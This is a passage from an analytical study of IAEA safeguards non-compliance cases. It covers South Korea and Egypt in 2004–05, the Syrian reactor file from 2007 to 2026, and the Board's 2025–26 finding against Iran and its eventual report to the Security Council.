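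The refusals did not put South Korea in breach, because the agency had asked for the visits only "as a transparency measure". The Additional Protocol took effect for South Korea in February 2004. Inspectors entered the centre the following month, but South Korea would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It disclosed the laser enrichment along with that declaration. The protocol led to an admission that two voluntary requests had not, although the delay could have given South Korea time to remove evidence.

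South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute did not tell its own ministry about the enrichment until late June 2004 and apparently thought the quantity was small enough to hide.

ElBaradei called South Korea's failure to report the work "a matter of serious concern" but used neither "non-compliance" nor "breach". The Board discussed the case on 26 November. The Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, said in her published conclusion that the Board shared the concern (IAEA, 2004). She added that the quantities were not significant, that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating actively. The Board made no finding of non-compliance and sent no report to the Security Council.

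### Egypt, 2004–2005

IAEA staff discovered Egypt's breaches by reading scientific papers that described work Egypt had never declared. Egypt's atomic energy authority had written some of these papers. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004, and inspectors visited the Inshas research centre in October.

Egypt had not declared 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, which is used to make uranium metal and enrichment gas. It had also failed to declare three kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. A state can use such work to learn how to produce and separate bomb material. Egypt said it had misunderstood its obligations, particularly for small quantities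 used in research.

In February 2005 ElBaradei reported "repeated failures" by Egypt and called them "a matter of concern", leaving out the word "serious", which he had used for South Korea. The Board endorsed his report through its chair and adopted no resolution. It did not publish the report, although it had published the one on South Korea. Some suspected ElBaradei of leniency because he was Egyptian, but Olli Heinonen, a senior safeguards official, told Findlay that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case, partly because he was standing for re-election.

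The February report was the only one the Board received on Egypt, but the case was not over. Goldschmidt describes how Egypt gave the agency more unreported material between 2004 and 2006, which the agency first disclosed to its members in its annual safeguards report for 2008 (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas. When an IAEA official mentioned them at a conference, Egypt's ambassador accused the agency of incompetence or bad intent. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own failings, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days. The agency declared the earlier issues closed without establishing where the particles came from.

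### Confession, cooperation and alliances

The amount of material does not explain why the Board found Romania in non-compliance but not South Korea. South Korea had created about seven times as much plutonium, though it probably separated less, and it had also enriched uranium. Cooperation explains why none of the four states was penalized, but not why the Board found only Romania and Libya in non-compliance. Those two had come forward, whereas South Korea had misled the agency and Egypt admitted its work only after the agency had found evidence of it.

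The attitude of the accused government probably mattered more. Romania's new leaders were exposing the regime they had replaced, so a finding did them no harm. Libya had admitted to seeking nuclear weapons and had already agreed to the terms of its disarmament, so a finding was hard to avoid and Libya could easily accept it. South Korea lobbied intensely in Washington against a report to the Security Council because it did not want the world to associate it with North Korea and Iran.

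American officials were divided. State Department officials responsible for Korea wanted to protect an ally, while John Bolton suggested that a report to the Council would help prove that South Korea was not seeking weapons. Some suspected that he wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. At the November meeting the American ambassador argued that the case was not worth reporting. ElBaradei took this as vindication, since the United States had insisted that Iran's breaches go to the Council automatically.

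Goldschmidt adds that South Korea was then taking part in the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which would have made a report embarrassing. He thinks the Board spared Egypt partly because it had just spared South Korea and wanted to avoid putting Egypt in the same category as Iran. He ran the safeguards department at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he also had a stake in the matter. According to Heinonen, he had wanted to formally accuse Egypt of non-compliance.

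### What counts as non-compliance

These outcomes would be easier to defend if only some breaches counted as non-compliance. Carlson's test of "material breach" comes closest to justifying them. Under this test, the agency should presume that a failure to declare material may be part of a plan to divert it, unless the state shows otherwise. Carlson attributes the failures in South Korea and Egypt to problems such as poor training, misunderstanding and weak regulators, and argues that the Board could reasonably be satisfied that neither state had diverted anything. But it is hard to see how Romania's 100 milligrams was a material breach if South Korea's experiments were not.

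Goldschmidt sets a much lower threshold, counting any failure to declare nuclear material or activities as non-compliance if it went on for a long time or the state concealed it deliberately. All four cases meet this test. He also rejects the excuses made for Egypt. If publishing a paper about an experiment made up for not declaring it, any state with a secret programme could publish something and claim an oversight. The age of some of the work is no excuse either, since the irradiation experiments had continued until about the time the agency began investigating.

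Australia took the opposite view at the Board's November 2004 meeting. It argued that "not every safeguards breach amounts to non-compliance" and that the term should cover only breaches with possible implications for international peace and security. This would have excluded South Korea, as Australia intended. Findlay objects that the Security Council should judge such implications, and that they may not be visible early on. North Korea's undeclared plutonium also looked like a small quantity at first.

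Peter Jenkins, the former British governor, instead identified five features shared by the cases that needed reporting to the Council: undeclared work related to bomb material, material missing from safeguards, concealment, deliberate evasion, and some reason to suspect that the state wanted to be able to build weapons. Libya fits well. South Korea has the first two and arguably the next two, but inspectors found no evidence of the last. Romania's case does not fit easily, because the inspectors were confirming what a new government had volunteered. Jenkins drew his list from the serious cases, so it cannot explain why the Board also found non-compliance in a trivial one.

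### Must the Board find and report every breach?

Those who think the Board has a duty to report non-compliance rely on the word "shall" in Article XII.C. The Statute binds the Board whatever a safeguards agreement contains, and even agreements with states outside the IAEA refer to Article XII.C. Goldschmidt holds that the Board must report any case of non-compliance. By that standard, the Board was right to report Romania and Libya and should also have reported South Korea and Egypt.

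But Article XII.C requires the Board to report a state only after a finding of non-compliance, and it does not expressly require the Board to make that finding. Goldschmidt himself accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding if it judges that the circumstances do not warrant one. The Board could therefore decline to report South Korea and Egypt without clearly breaking the Statute. It avoided the question of non-compliance by adopting a chair's summary instead of a resolution, although the facts were hardly in dispute. This is a weakness in the rule, because a Board that does not want to report a state can decline to say whether the state's conduct was non-compliance.

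The argument that reporting is optional starts from the safeguards agreements, under which the Board "may" report. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues that a state's safeguards agreement governs its relationship with the agency, and that the Statute takes effect only through that agreement. She notes that some states with safeguards agreements do not belong to the IAEA, so the power to report them cannot depend on the Statute alone. The agency's legal office similarly advised during the Iran case that the Board could choose whether to report even after finding non-compliance.

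Carlson replies, citing the negotiating history, that "may" only adds a power to report a state on strong suspicion and does not let the Board leave a proven breach unreported.

The four cases support Carlson's view on this point. The Board never found a state in non-compliance and then decided not to report it. If the governors had thought they could, they could have found South Korea in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and not reported it to the Security Council. Instead they made no finding, which suggests that they expected a finding to lead to a report. The evidence is not conclusive, because the legal office's advice never reached the Board and some governors may not have known they could make a finding without reporting it. But when the Board postponed its report on Iran in 2005, it still described that report as "required".

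Findlay defends flexibility on practical grounds. No case has followed the path laid out in the Statute, and governments would argue over what "significant" or "deliberate" meant under any definition of non-compliance. Governors will always consider whether the accused state is an ally and whether the Council is likely to act. Jenkins adds that a precise definition might let a majority refuse to report a dangerous case because it fell outside the wording.

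Flexibility is consistent with all four outcomes, but also with almost any others, so it can't be used to judge whether the Board treated South Korea fairly. Findlay, however, recommends that the Board report all such cases to the Council, at least for information, even when the breach is old or minor. By that standard, the Board should have reported South Korea and Egypt. He therefore disagrees with Goldschmidt mostly about whether reporting should be automatic.

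### The argument this gave Iran

Goldschmidt calls the decisions on South Korea and Egypt "unfortunate precedents" and says that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistency. Iran could argue that politics led the Board to treat undeclared enrichment and plutonium work as non-compliance in one country and as a concern in another. *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) makes the same charge. It notes that ElBaradei's reports on Iran and South Korea came out in the same week in November 2004, and that South Korea had enriched uranium to a far higher level than Iran.

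The comparison with Iran is weaker than it looks. That November the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance either. It did so ten months later, after Iran had resumed uranium conversion. Iran was also building an industrial enrichment plant, while South Korea had produced a fifth of a gram of enriched uranium. Iran had used about 400 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride in undeclared experiments, six times the amount that Egypt had failed to declare. Goldschmidt wants the Board to go back and find both South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, but he agrees that their cases differed from Iran's because neither showed signs of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment.

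Those differences could justify a milder response to South Korea and Egypt, but they do not show that either country had complied. The leniency made it easier for Iran to present the February 2006 report as a political act, though it did not excuse Iran's breaches. The Board could have avoided giving Iran that argument, with little downside, by finding both countries in non-compliance, commending their corrections and reporting them for information, as it had done with Libya months before.

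## Syria, 2007–2026: a report the Security Council did not act on

The IAEA first heard about the suspect building in Syria months after Israel had bombed it and Syria had cleared away the ruins. In North Korea and Iran, the agency could at least name a standing building that it wanted to enter.

### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Dair Alzour (Deir ez-Zor). Syria levelled the site within weeks and then put up a new building there. In April 2008 the United States gave the IAEA intelligence, including photographs apparently taken inside the original building before the raid. American officials said the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help to make plutonium. ElBaradei, then Director General, criticised Israel for bombing the site before the agency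 could investigate, and the United States for holding back what it knew.

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, from 22 to 24 June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, which Syria had not declared there. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. Some munitions contain uranium, but the agency found that the particles' composition and shape did not fit that explanation.

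The inspectors asked to return and to see three other sites that might have served the reactor. Syria refused, saying that all of them were military sites unrelated to nuclear work. Satellite images showed that Syria had landscaped the three sites and removed large containers soon after the agency first asked about the sites.

### Judging a building that was gone

ElBaradei left office in 2009 without concluding whether the building was a reactor. On 24 May 2011 his successor, Amano, reported that it "was very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared.

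Amano's staff at the IAEA first evaluated the American intelligence and then found public data that seemed to confirm it, according to Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment. The data included unclassified French satellite radar images, Hibbs wrote in a second Carnegie article that month. The building was the right size and shape for a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea, and the pumps on the river could have cooled one.

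The agency also examined Syria's attempts to buy graphite, which slows neutrons in this type of reactor; barite, which can be used in radiation shielding; and pumping equipment. Syria said the graphite was for the steel industry, the barite for radiotherapy centres and the pumping equipment for water purification. Each explanation was possible, but together they required several coincidences, and Syria gave the inspectors no supporting documents.

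Iran still objects to this way of working. In its *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation to the IAEA argued that the agency should not base its conclusions solely on third-party information, satellite pictures and uncorroborated inferences. The principle is reasonable, since a government that supplies intelligence may have its own reasons to accuse a state. But it fits the Syrian case poorly, because the agency also had its own samples. A state that has bulldozed a site and then refuses follow-up visits also has little standing to demand better evidence.

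Even so, the Board of Governors treated the reactor's existence as a fact, although Amano had reported it only as a strong probability.

### A finding about the reactor, not the refusals

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, 16 days after Amano's assessment but almost three years after the only visit. Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* gives the vote count that diplomats leaked: 17 in favour, six against and 11 abstentions, with Mongolia absent. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against. The finding won a clear majority of the votes cast, but fewer than half of the 35 governors supported it. This was by far the weakest support the Board had given to any finding of non-compliance.

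The Board relied on two failures. Syria had not declared that it was building a reactor and had not provided design information about it, according to the agency announcement recorded in *IAEA Board of Governors Conclude June Meeting* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2011). Syria had accepted the rule requiring early notice of new plants, so it could not use the argument Iran had made about Natanz.

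Syria's refusals appear only in the preamble of the resolution (IAEA, 2011), where the Board noted "with serious concern" that Syria had not cooperated with repeated requests for access and had refused to discuss the site substantively since June 2008. Refusal had been the main ground for the finding against North Korea in 1993, but in Syria's case it was background that explained why the agency had to rely on inference.

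The Board could have reported Syria under paragraph 19, based on the agency's inability to verify, without deciding what the building had been. But that would have been an odd charge against a state whose declared material was not the problem, and a finding about an undeclared reactor was simpler to explain. Some supporters of the resolution told Hibbs that it offered a new model for dealing with states that refuse to cooperate. The resolution does show that a state cannot prevent a finding just by keeping inspectors out. This approach depends, however, on someone having good evidence from before the site disappeared, and in this case the evidence came largely from one government's intelligence service.

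### The Security Council

The Secretary-General passed the Board's resolution and Amano's report to the Council on 16 June (UN, 2011). The agency briefed the Council's members behind closed doors on 14 July. They adopted no resolution and issued no statement, so Syria did not receive even a mild request like the one made to North Korea in 1993.

Russia and China opposed action, arguing that the building no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace. China's ambassador asked reporters whether the Council should discuss everything that had happened in the past. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, several other members of the Board had questioned the grounds for sending the case to the Council.

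The argument has some merit, since a destroyed reactor cannot make plutonium. But a reactor close to completion needs fuel, and nobody outside Syria knew where the fuel was. Fifteen years later, inspectors confirmed that Syria held 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The Council could not have known this in 2011, but the missing fuel was a reason to insist on access even though the building was gone.

The timing also made agreement unlikely. In March 2011 Russia and China had let the Council authorise force in Libya, and both came to regret it because of how NATO used that authority. Syria's government was violently suppressing protests when the Board voted. That October Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the crackdown, which suggests that they would have blocked one on the reactor too. Their votes against the Board's finding on Syria were an early sign that the Council would not act. Both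 had voted to report Iran in 2006, and the Council acted on that report within months.

Western governments had presented the vote as a defence of the safeguards system's credibility, but it did Syria little harm. Syria's envoy called the result "regrettable" but suggested that Syria would not retaliate, according to Antara News. Agency officials held talks in Damascus that October but did not get access. The civil war then made visits even harder, and the question stayed on the Board's agenda for years without progress.

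### The special inspection nobody requested

The agency could have demanded a special inspection of the three related places, as Blix had in North Korea, but neither ElBaradei nor Amano did. Amano came closest in November 2010, when he wrote to Syria's foreign minister to ask for prompt access. Syria responded by giving access to a plant at Homs that had produced uranium concentrate, but not to the places he most wanted to see.

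Goldschmidt was among those who publicly called for a special inspection in 2009, and American diplomats were raising the idea by 2010. The argument for it is mostly legal. Syria could treat the agency's letters as voluntary requests. If it had refused a special inspection, the Board could have found a breach, as it had with North Korea, without proving anything about the building. The agency had also not demanded a special inspection since 1993, and going that long without using the power made it harder to use.

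Opponents of a special inspection expected Syria to refuse. The only precedent had led North Korea to announce that it was leaving the NPT, and the agency would have needed support from a divided Board. Syria had also had time to clean the three places. If it had agreed and the inspectors had found nothing, it could have claimed that they had cleared it.

Later discoveries partly test these arguments. One of the three places still held traces of processed uranium in 2024, so inspectors who got in around 2009 would probably have found them despite the landscaping, and the risk of finding nothing was smaller than it looked. They would still have missed the fuel if it was already at the site where Syria's new government later found it, because the agency did not know about that site. On balance the case for asking for access was stronger, since a refusal would have done the agency little further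 harm. Asking probably would not have changed the outcome at the Security Council, because Russia's and China's main objections were not about the evidence.

### How the sites reopened

Inspectors regained access in two stages, the first while President Bashar al-Assad was still in power. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, met Assad in Damascus in March 2024. Later that year Syria let inspectors take samples at the three related places, which it had refused to do for 16 years. No new penalty or deadline preceded the change.

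Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 Grossi took the results to Damascus, where the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Samples from one of the three places contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. According to the agency's report, quoted by Report.az, the new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles. They let inspectors take more samples.

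The largest discovery came from Syria itself, when the government told the agency about an undeclared site in a letter of 17 July 2026 and invited inspectors to examine it. Grossi went there in August and had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, he says in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The agency measured about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Grossi's team also saw a store of graphite, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

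Meanwhile Syrian crews, working with the agency, dug up the bombed site. On 29 August inspectors saw the uncovered cooling system and confirmed that it was consistent with a reactor's. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) summarises the report that Grossi sent to member states on 1 September. The report lists a reactor under construction, a plant that made its fuel and a fuel store, all of which the former government had failed to declare. The 2011 judgement was therefore correct. Grossi told reporters that the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged".

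### Where the file stands

On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the investigation with a resolution proposed by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. It passed unanimously and to applause, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The Board took Syria's non-compliance off its regular agenda 15 years and three months after the finding, a step it had never taken for Iraq.

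According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), Syria had by then handed over design information and accounting reports for the undeclared facilities, which the Board accused it in 2011 of failing to do, and the uranium was under safeguards. Cameras now monitor the store. The uranium will stay in Syria unless the Syrian government decides otherwise.

Britain's representative, Farrey (2026), asked in *Syria* for further reports on where the uranium came from, which could help show who helped Assad's government. In early September the agency was still waiting for some sample results, and the excavation was not finished. The Board asked Grossi to keep reporting on this work. Syria had not yet brought an Additional Protocol into force, though Britain and the EU urged it to.

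### What the report contributed

The Board's 2011 report did not get the sites opened. Assad's government ignored it for 13 years, and the Council imposed no penalty that might have changed its mind. Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet (2026) report in *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu* that Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shibani, described the 2026 invitation as a choice free of any imposition. His government has an interest in saying so, but the record supports him.

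Like Romania's new leaders in 1992, Syria's were exposing the regime they had replaced, so candour did them little harm. It also had benefits, because Shibani wants foreign support for a civilian nuclear programme and the new government was trying to repair its relations with other states. The EU had fully restored its cooperation agreement with Syria in May 2026, two months before the letter about the hidden site.

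The finding may have helped in a smaller way. Shibani said he expected the Board to close the file that had been open since 2011, so the finding gave his government something specific to clear and the agency something to offer in return. Farrey argued that the Board had been right to keep the item on its agenda until then. That seems fair, although the effect depended on a government that wanted its name cleared. Assad's government had been content to leave the file open, and through nearly 14 years of civil war the agency did not know that 73 tonnes of uranium metal were in the country.

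## Iran, 2018–2026: fifteen months from finding to report

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the Board did not report the finding to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. In the meantime inspectors lost track of a stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The Board had to decide what obligations a state still has to the agency after other states attack its nuclear sites.

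### Uranium traces at undeclared places

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran then dropped some of its commitments. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early notice of new plants. But the 2025 finding mainly concerned much older work.

Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places where Iran had never declared any nuclear activity. The agency concluded that three of these sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it. The agency doesn't know where it went. The agency also could not account for some of the uranium that a Tehran laboratory used in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000. Newsday reported that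 Western officials suspected the traces were further evidence of a secret weapons programme.

Iran maintained that it had declared everything required. From 2019 the agency asked Iran to explain the particles and did not find its answers technically credible. Iran also cleaned up some of the locations.

Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board declared five times that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to cooperate, using the wording of paragraph 18 of the model agreement. The Board had found North Korea in non-compliance five weeks after making such a call in 1993, but it waited five years after its first call to Iran to make the same finding.

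On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board a comprehensive assessment. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at the three places. He could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or still kept it outside safeguards. He wrote that until Iran helped to settle this, the agency could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

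### The finding of 12 June 2025

AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that, according to diplomats who leaked the vote, 19 governors were in favour, three were against (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstained. Only one earlier Board finding of non-compliance, against Syria in 2011, had passed with fewer votes in favour.

The Board's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), relied on three provisions. The Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to give the agency "full and timely cooperation" on undeclared material constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It also found, under Article 19 of Iran's agreement (paragraph 19 of the model), that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board had not used Article 19 in 2005. Finally, it found that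 the case raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4.

In 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate, and put Grossi's conclusions about the undeclared material in the preamble. Its 2005 finding had been about what Iran failed to report. The 2025 finding was closer in this respect to the one against North Korea in 1993. Because the finding rested on the failure to cooperate, the Board did not have to prove what had happened at Turquzabad, and Iran could remove the need for further Board action by supplying explanations and access that the agency verified.

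The Board then postponed the report, much as it had in 2005, saying it would "address the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C" later. It also expressed support for the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States, which suggests that it again meant to use the unsent report as leverage.

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador, told the Board that the resolution was "legally flawed" because Grossi's assessment had confirmed there was no evidence of non-compliance or diversion (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). Najafi had a point about diversion, which Grossi had not established. But Grossi had reported undeclared material and years of inadequate answers, which are evidence of non-compliance. Under Article 19, the Board can report a state if the agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted.

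### Did the finding help to prepare the attacks?

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Iranian officials have since accused Grossi and the Board of paving the way for the attacks. The timing makes the accusation easy to understand, because the IAEA had just declared that it could not vouch for Iran's programme, and the United States, one of the four governments that drafted the resolution, joined the bombing ten days later.

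There is little evidence that the finding did more than provide a talking point for the war. An air force cannot prepare a 12-day campaign overnight, and the inspectors had been asking the same questions since 2019. The finding concerned Iran's lack of cooperation over a programme that had ended two decades earlier, which is a poor argument for an urgent strike. Iran's fast-growing stock of highly enriched uranium, which the agency had been reporting anyway, gave advocates of war a better argument. Iran and the United States had also held five rounds of talks that spring, mediated by Oman, according to the UN Security Council (2025), and the Board had encouraged them to continue.

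Grossi's defence, given in Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*, is that the agency's reports contain "technical facts, not political judgments". That fairly describes his assessment but not the Board's decision, since governments chose when to put the resolution to a vote. Those governments may well have given the attackers some political cover, but they gave them no legal authority, because a finding under Article XII.C does not permit force and the Board had not yet reported it to the Council.

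On the first day of the attacks, Grossi reminded the Board that, under General Conference resolutions, an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later complained that Grossi and the agency had not condemned the strikes, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*. Iran has used the lack of a condemnation to argue that the agency is not impartial.

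### What the inspectors lost

Before the attacks, inspectors could measure Iran's declared uranium even though they could not explain the old traces. Grossi's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kilograms. Of this, 440.9 kilograms contained up to 60 per cent uranium-235, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. By an IAEA yardstick, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors, who are supposed to check such material every month, had verified all but eight kilograms of it and estimated the rest.

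The IAEA lost access before Iran refused to cooperate. It stopped its inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a domestic decision could not change Iran's treaty obligations (UN News, 2025).

Inspectors began to regain some access in late August, when they returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. By 19 November, according to Grossi's statement to the Board in IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the damaged ones.

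Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. By the agency's count, the attacks of June 2025 affected seven that held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. The attacks did not affect thirteen others. The remaining one is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, and the agency had planned to inspect it on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that, 17 months later, it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

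In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to check the contents. Iran answered the same day that the tunnels and the new plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. Strikes damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Since then inspectors have returned only to Bushehr, in June and September 2026.

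### The resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026

The Board adopted three more resolutions after the finding. Support grew from 19 votes to 23, contrary to the trend Findlay found for 1991 to 2011, although the Board's membership also changed between the votes.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | On Iran's conduct | On the report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Finding of non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared places | Postponed |
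| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demand for data on the uranium stock and access to it | No report under Article XII.C |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | 2025 finding recalled; regret over refused access to declared material | Still owed |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Earlier resolutions reaffirmed | Sent |

In November 2025 the Board told Iran to account for its nuclear material and to let the agency verify the account. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). The Board also asked Grossi to report every quarter to both the Board and the Security Council on whether Iran was obeying the older Council resolutions, which had returned that September with the UN sanctions. This reopened an agenda item that the Board had closed in 2015. The Council would now receive regular reports on Iran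 even if the Board never sent the non-compliance report it owed.

Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid". Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, treats the resolution as the trigger. The Board had demanded more access, and as an immediate result the inspectors lost the only agreed procedure for getting it.

The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026 (IAEA, 2026) contains its fullest response to the refusal of access after the strikes. The Board first recalled its 2025 finding, which was about undeclared places. It then said that it "deeply regrets" Iran's failure to remedy this non-compliance over the past 12 months, "including its failure to provide" the information and access needed to check declared material.

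The word "including" joins two separate matters. Iran could have let inspectors into the bombed plants without explaining the particles from Turquzabad, or explained the particles without letting inspectors in. The sentence makes sense only if the underlying breach is a general refusal to cooperate. Even then, the Board regretted the refusal and did not use the verb "finds", which it had used a year earlier. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) states that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 because Iran refused access. The Board's wording does not support this. The finding dates from June 2025, before the attacks, and the Board has never formally found that a state breaks its agreement by keeping inspectors out of sites that another state has bombed.

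The Board had grounds for a new finding. In the same resolution it called access to the declared material "essential and urgent", and Carlson holds that ignoring such a call is enough to justify a finding. The resolution also repeated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. In 2025 this applied to old, undeclared material, but by June 2026 Grossi had also been unable to draw a conclusion about declared material, including the 440.9 kilograms. A new finding would have been easy to defend on the facts, but it would have forced the governors to debate how far the attacks excused Iran, when the United States was one of the resolution's sponsors. Recalling the old finding avoided that debate.

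The Board ended by saying it stood ready to address "the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C". A year after the finding, it still acknowledged that the report was required but had not made it.

### September 2026: the report

On 9 September 2026 the Board passed the resolution with 23 votes in favour, Russia, China and Niger against, and eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). It asked Grossi to report the new resolution and the earlier ones to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, as Article XII.C requires. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), he was to include the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026 and his own latest report. The file sent to the Security Council therefore covered Iran's refusal of access, but the finding of non-compliance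 still dated from before the war.

The American ambassador introduced the draft on behalf of its four sponsors and spent much of his speech on the Board's conduct. In the speech, reproduced in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), he called reporting a "mandatory obligation" and listed the meetings at which the Board had put it off: June, September and November 2025, then March and June 2026. He said the Board had given Iran a chance to change course each time, and its patience had not improved Iran's cooperation.

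It is unclear how much such a duty constrains the Board if the Board can defer it five times without breaking any rule. The sponsors could have proposed the report at any of those meetings, so the speech was also a criticism of their own choices.

The threat of a report had achieved more in 2003–2005, when it kept Iran applying the Additional Protocol for more than two years. The Council had not yet passed a resolution against Iran, so Iran still had something to avoid. By the autumn of 2025, UN sanctions had returned by another route and the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's main plants. A report could add little to that. The delay in reporting may have helped keep diplomacy open, since Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The bombing resumed two days after the second meeting.

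The Board closed its case on Syria the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council. In a second statement that week, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the Western governments hoped that Iran could "choose a different path", as other states on the Board's agenda had. But Syria's new leaders were exposing the actions of a government they had overthrown, and nobody was threatening to bomb the sites they showed to inspectors.

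### Iran's case for refusing

Iran had warned that it would retaliate if the resolution passed. Instead, it let inspectors into Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, so the agency did not lose access there over the report. Najafi told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November he argued that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

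The argument has some support. The agency had pulled out its own inspectors because of the danger, and Grossi called the situation unprecedented. General international law also excuses a state that cannot perform a duty because of an unforeseen event outside its control. The 2001 articles on state responsibility by the UN's International Law Commission use the very words "materially impossible". But the excuse lasts only as long as the impossibility does, and it doesn't cover duties that have merely become harder or more dangerous to perform.

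Several facts count against the claim that inspection is impossible. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments, citing Grossi, told the Board in November 2026 that there was "no current technical reason" keeping inspectors out. Vehicles were using the tunnel entrance at Isfahan in February, so people could get at least that far. Inspectors returned to Bushehr even though strikes had hit the site. Since the second attack, Iran has not let them into the other undamaged facilities, where the argument about ruins does not apply.

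Some of the agency's requests did not require anyone to enter a damaged building. Article 68 of Iran's agreement obliges Iran to send a report on the affected material "without delay", and the agency reminded it of this in November 2025. For the Isfahan plant that inspectors had not seen, the agency offered to examine the design documents at the atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran. Iran provided neither the report nor the documents.

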